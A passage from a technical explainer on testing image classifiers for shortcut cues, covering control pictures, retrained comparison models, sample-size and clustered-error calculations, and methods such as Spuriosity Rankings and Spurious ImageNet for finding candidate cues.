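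Pictures known to lack the object are another useful control. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) examines a program that detects grape diseases. The program did best on mosaic virus, the class with the fewest examples, whose annotation boxes were about ten times as large as the others. The researchers suspected that it had learned box size as a shortcut, so they ran it on 5,156 pictures from FieldPlant, a separate plant collection with no grape mosaic virus. Nobody therefore had to judge by eye whether a leaf had the disease. False detections were concentrated in one class. A bias toward common classes could not explain this, because rarer classes tended to receive more false detections (a rank correlation of −0.64). The control does not by itself prove that box size was the cause.

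#### A retrained model

A frozen model's score of 50% on the ground alone is more informative if the tester also trains a new model on the same kind of crops. In the example, the new model would reach about 95%, which would show that the crops contain a learnable cue. The frozen model's low score is then evidence that it does not use the ground, at least when the ground appears in a crop.

If the new model also scores 50%, the crops contained no usable cue, and the frozen model's low score is little evidence of what it relies on. As with the tissue slides, the tester must keep all pictures from the same patient, farm or camera on the same side of the split.

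### Crops found by a search

When a search has picked the crops, the tester needs a second set of pictures that the search never used. With 1,000 photographs, for example, the search could use 500, and the tester would report the accuracy of a fixed crop rule on only the other 500. Alavi applies the same principle to a mathematical bound on a model's error, which requires data and human checks that were not used to find the cues.

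The probe also needs a second model, and how that model was trained determines what the comparison can show. A copy trained on the same pictures with a different random seed shows whether the failure comes from the dataset or from chance in one training run. If the copy does not fail, the failure may still be a real weakness of the first model, but the tester should not attribute it to the dataset. If a model trained on animals with shuffled backgrounds classifies the crops correctly, they contain enough of the animal to identify it. If that model also fails, the crops may simply be too hard.

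### How many crops

For two equally common classes, a tester may want to know whether a model's accuracy on context-only crops is really above 50%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses a normal approximation for this kind of problem. The number of independent crops is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the accuracy the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a model that only guesses would appear to differ from the baseline in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a model with accuracy p₁ four times out of five.

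For p₀ = 50% and p₁ = 55%, the formula gives about 780 crops. Detecting an accuracy of 60% would take about 190 crops, and detecting 52% would take about 4,900. If the classes are unequal in size and the score is plain accuracy, p₀ should be the accuracy of always guessing the largest class.

#### Several crops from one picture

Ten crops from each of 78 pictures are not 780 independent crops. If the model recognises the place or the light in a picture, it will tend to get all ten crops right or all ten wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions can refer to one passage. On one reading test, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

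When every picture supplies m crops, the correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same picture. With ten crops per picture and ρ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. The tester would then need about 4,300 crops from 430 pictures to match 780 independent ones. If ρ is 1, the extra crops add nothing and the tester needs 780 pictures.

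A tester who does not know ρ can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. This means repeatedly drawing pictures at random with replacement, keeping all the crops of each picture together, and recording how much the accuracy varies. If one patient or camera supplied many pictures, the tester draws patients or cameras instead and keeps all their pictures together. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of resampling for grouped questions in language-model tests.

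#### Paired comparisons

Because the full pictures and crops come from the same images, the tester can compare results picture by picture, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic works for one model on two versions of a picture. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 full pictures and 900 of the matching crops. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 1.2 points. If cropping changed 60 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the paired standard error is 0.8 points.

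Running many tests raises the risk of a false positive. Four models and five crop positions make 20 tests. If none of the crops contained a cue and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one passing at the 5% level. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require 0.25% for each, but this stricter threshold requires more crops.

### Finding candidate cues

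All this assumes that the tester has a cue in mind. If not, the tester can use the model or its training pictures to find candidate cues, then test those cues on new pictures.

#### Ranking pictures by what units respond to

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced a method that examines individual units of a network. *Hard ImageNet* later used the same approach to select its 15 classes.

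Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

1. For each class, a program selects the five units that contribute most to the class score in an adversarially trained network, whose units are easier for people to interpret.
2. People look at the five pictures that activate each unit most strongly, with heatmaps and versions that exaggerate what the unit detects. They decide whether the unit responds to the object or to something else.
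3. The program ranks the pictures in each class by how strongly they activate the units that respond to something else.

The score for the ranking is the average, over those units, of

(r − μ) / σ

where r is the unit's response to the picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses over the class. For otters, pictures with a lot of water come first and otters on land come last. A unit must be judged separately for each class, because one that detects flowers responds to the object in "daisy" but to the context in "monarch butterfly".

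People judged 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit, and marked 630 pairs, in 357 classes, in which the unit responded to something other than the object. The team then tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures of each of these classes. Every model did worse on the low-ranked pictures, by 10% to 30%. The models tended to have large drops in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models. This supports using one network to find candidate cues for others, though part of the agreement may arise because all the models were tested on the same pictures, some of which are hard for other reasons.

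In 15.7% of the classes, models on average did better without the cue. For example, they did worse on pictures of car wheels that prominently show a car, because "car" is a competing answer. But with only ten pictures at each end of the ranking, the result for a single class is very uncertain. If the true accuracies were 80% and 60%, the standard error of the difference would be 20 points. So the ranking is better for suggesting cues than for measuring reliance in one class. Its low-ranked pictures can also supply unedited photographs for the test.

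A unit can respond to a visual property that is hard to describe. In the agricultural networks that Dalal and colleagues examined, 40.2% of the tested links between neurons and measured properties in the middle layers passed, compared with only 12.0% in the deep layers, nearer the output. Simple measures of edges and texture may therefore be a poor substitute for having people look at the images.

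#### Web pictures with the cue but no object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to make the model predict the class on their own. They used combinations of units that account for the largest differences between training pictures of a class, rather than single units. One combination for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's training pictures. The single-unit method had missed this cue.

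One person examined ten combinations per class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 230 classes remained.

The team then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures, for photographs that show the cue without the object. These natural context-only pictures have no blank areas or enlarged fragments. Some are also conflict pictures, such as bees on a feeder, which four networks classified as hummingbirds even though ImageNet has a "bee" class.

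The researchers used these searches to build Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 pictures for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four networks had to classify it as the missing object. The score is the AUROC for distinguishing ordinary test pictures of the class from cue-only pictures.

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 0.630 |
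| ConvNeXt-L, trained on the standard 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, trained on the standard 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 |

Training on ImageNet-21k probably helps because some of the cues, such as bird feeders, have their own classes in that dataset. The team chose pictures that had already fooled networks, so the scores do not show how often a model would make such errors on ordinary photographs. This choice also puts the four networks used in the selection at a disadvantage in the comparison. A model that recognises the real object poorly will score lower too, which may explain part of the result for the first network, whose ordinary accuracy is only 57.4%.

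#### Removing patches and studying mistakes

For a vision transformer, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete one of a picture's 196 patches at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the right class falls. They then compute

largest fall from a patch outside the object's box / largest fall from a patch inside it

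A value above 1 means the outside patch is a candidate cue. Watermarks were among the common sources. The method is likely to miss a lawn, because deleting one patch of grass leaves many others. The team warns that an influential patch outside the box may show a second object or part of a badly labelled one, so a person has to check it.

Alavi uses a program to compare captions of pictures that the model gets wrong, or barely right, with captions of those it classifies confidently. If captions in the first group mention water more often, for instance, the program proposes water as a cue and tests it by editing pictures. Judged by keywords fixed in advance, the method found the known cue in four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two under a strict one. The gap arose mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals. The method can only find cues that a captioning program mentions, so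 it would probably miss compression settings or the trace of a camera.
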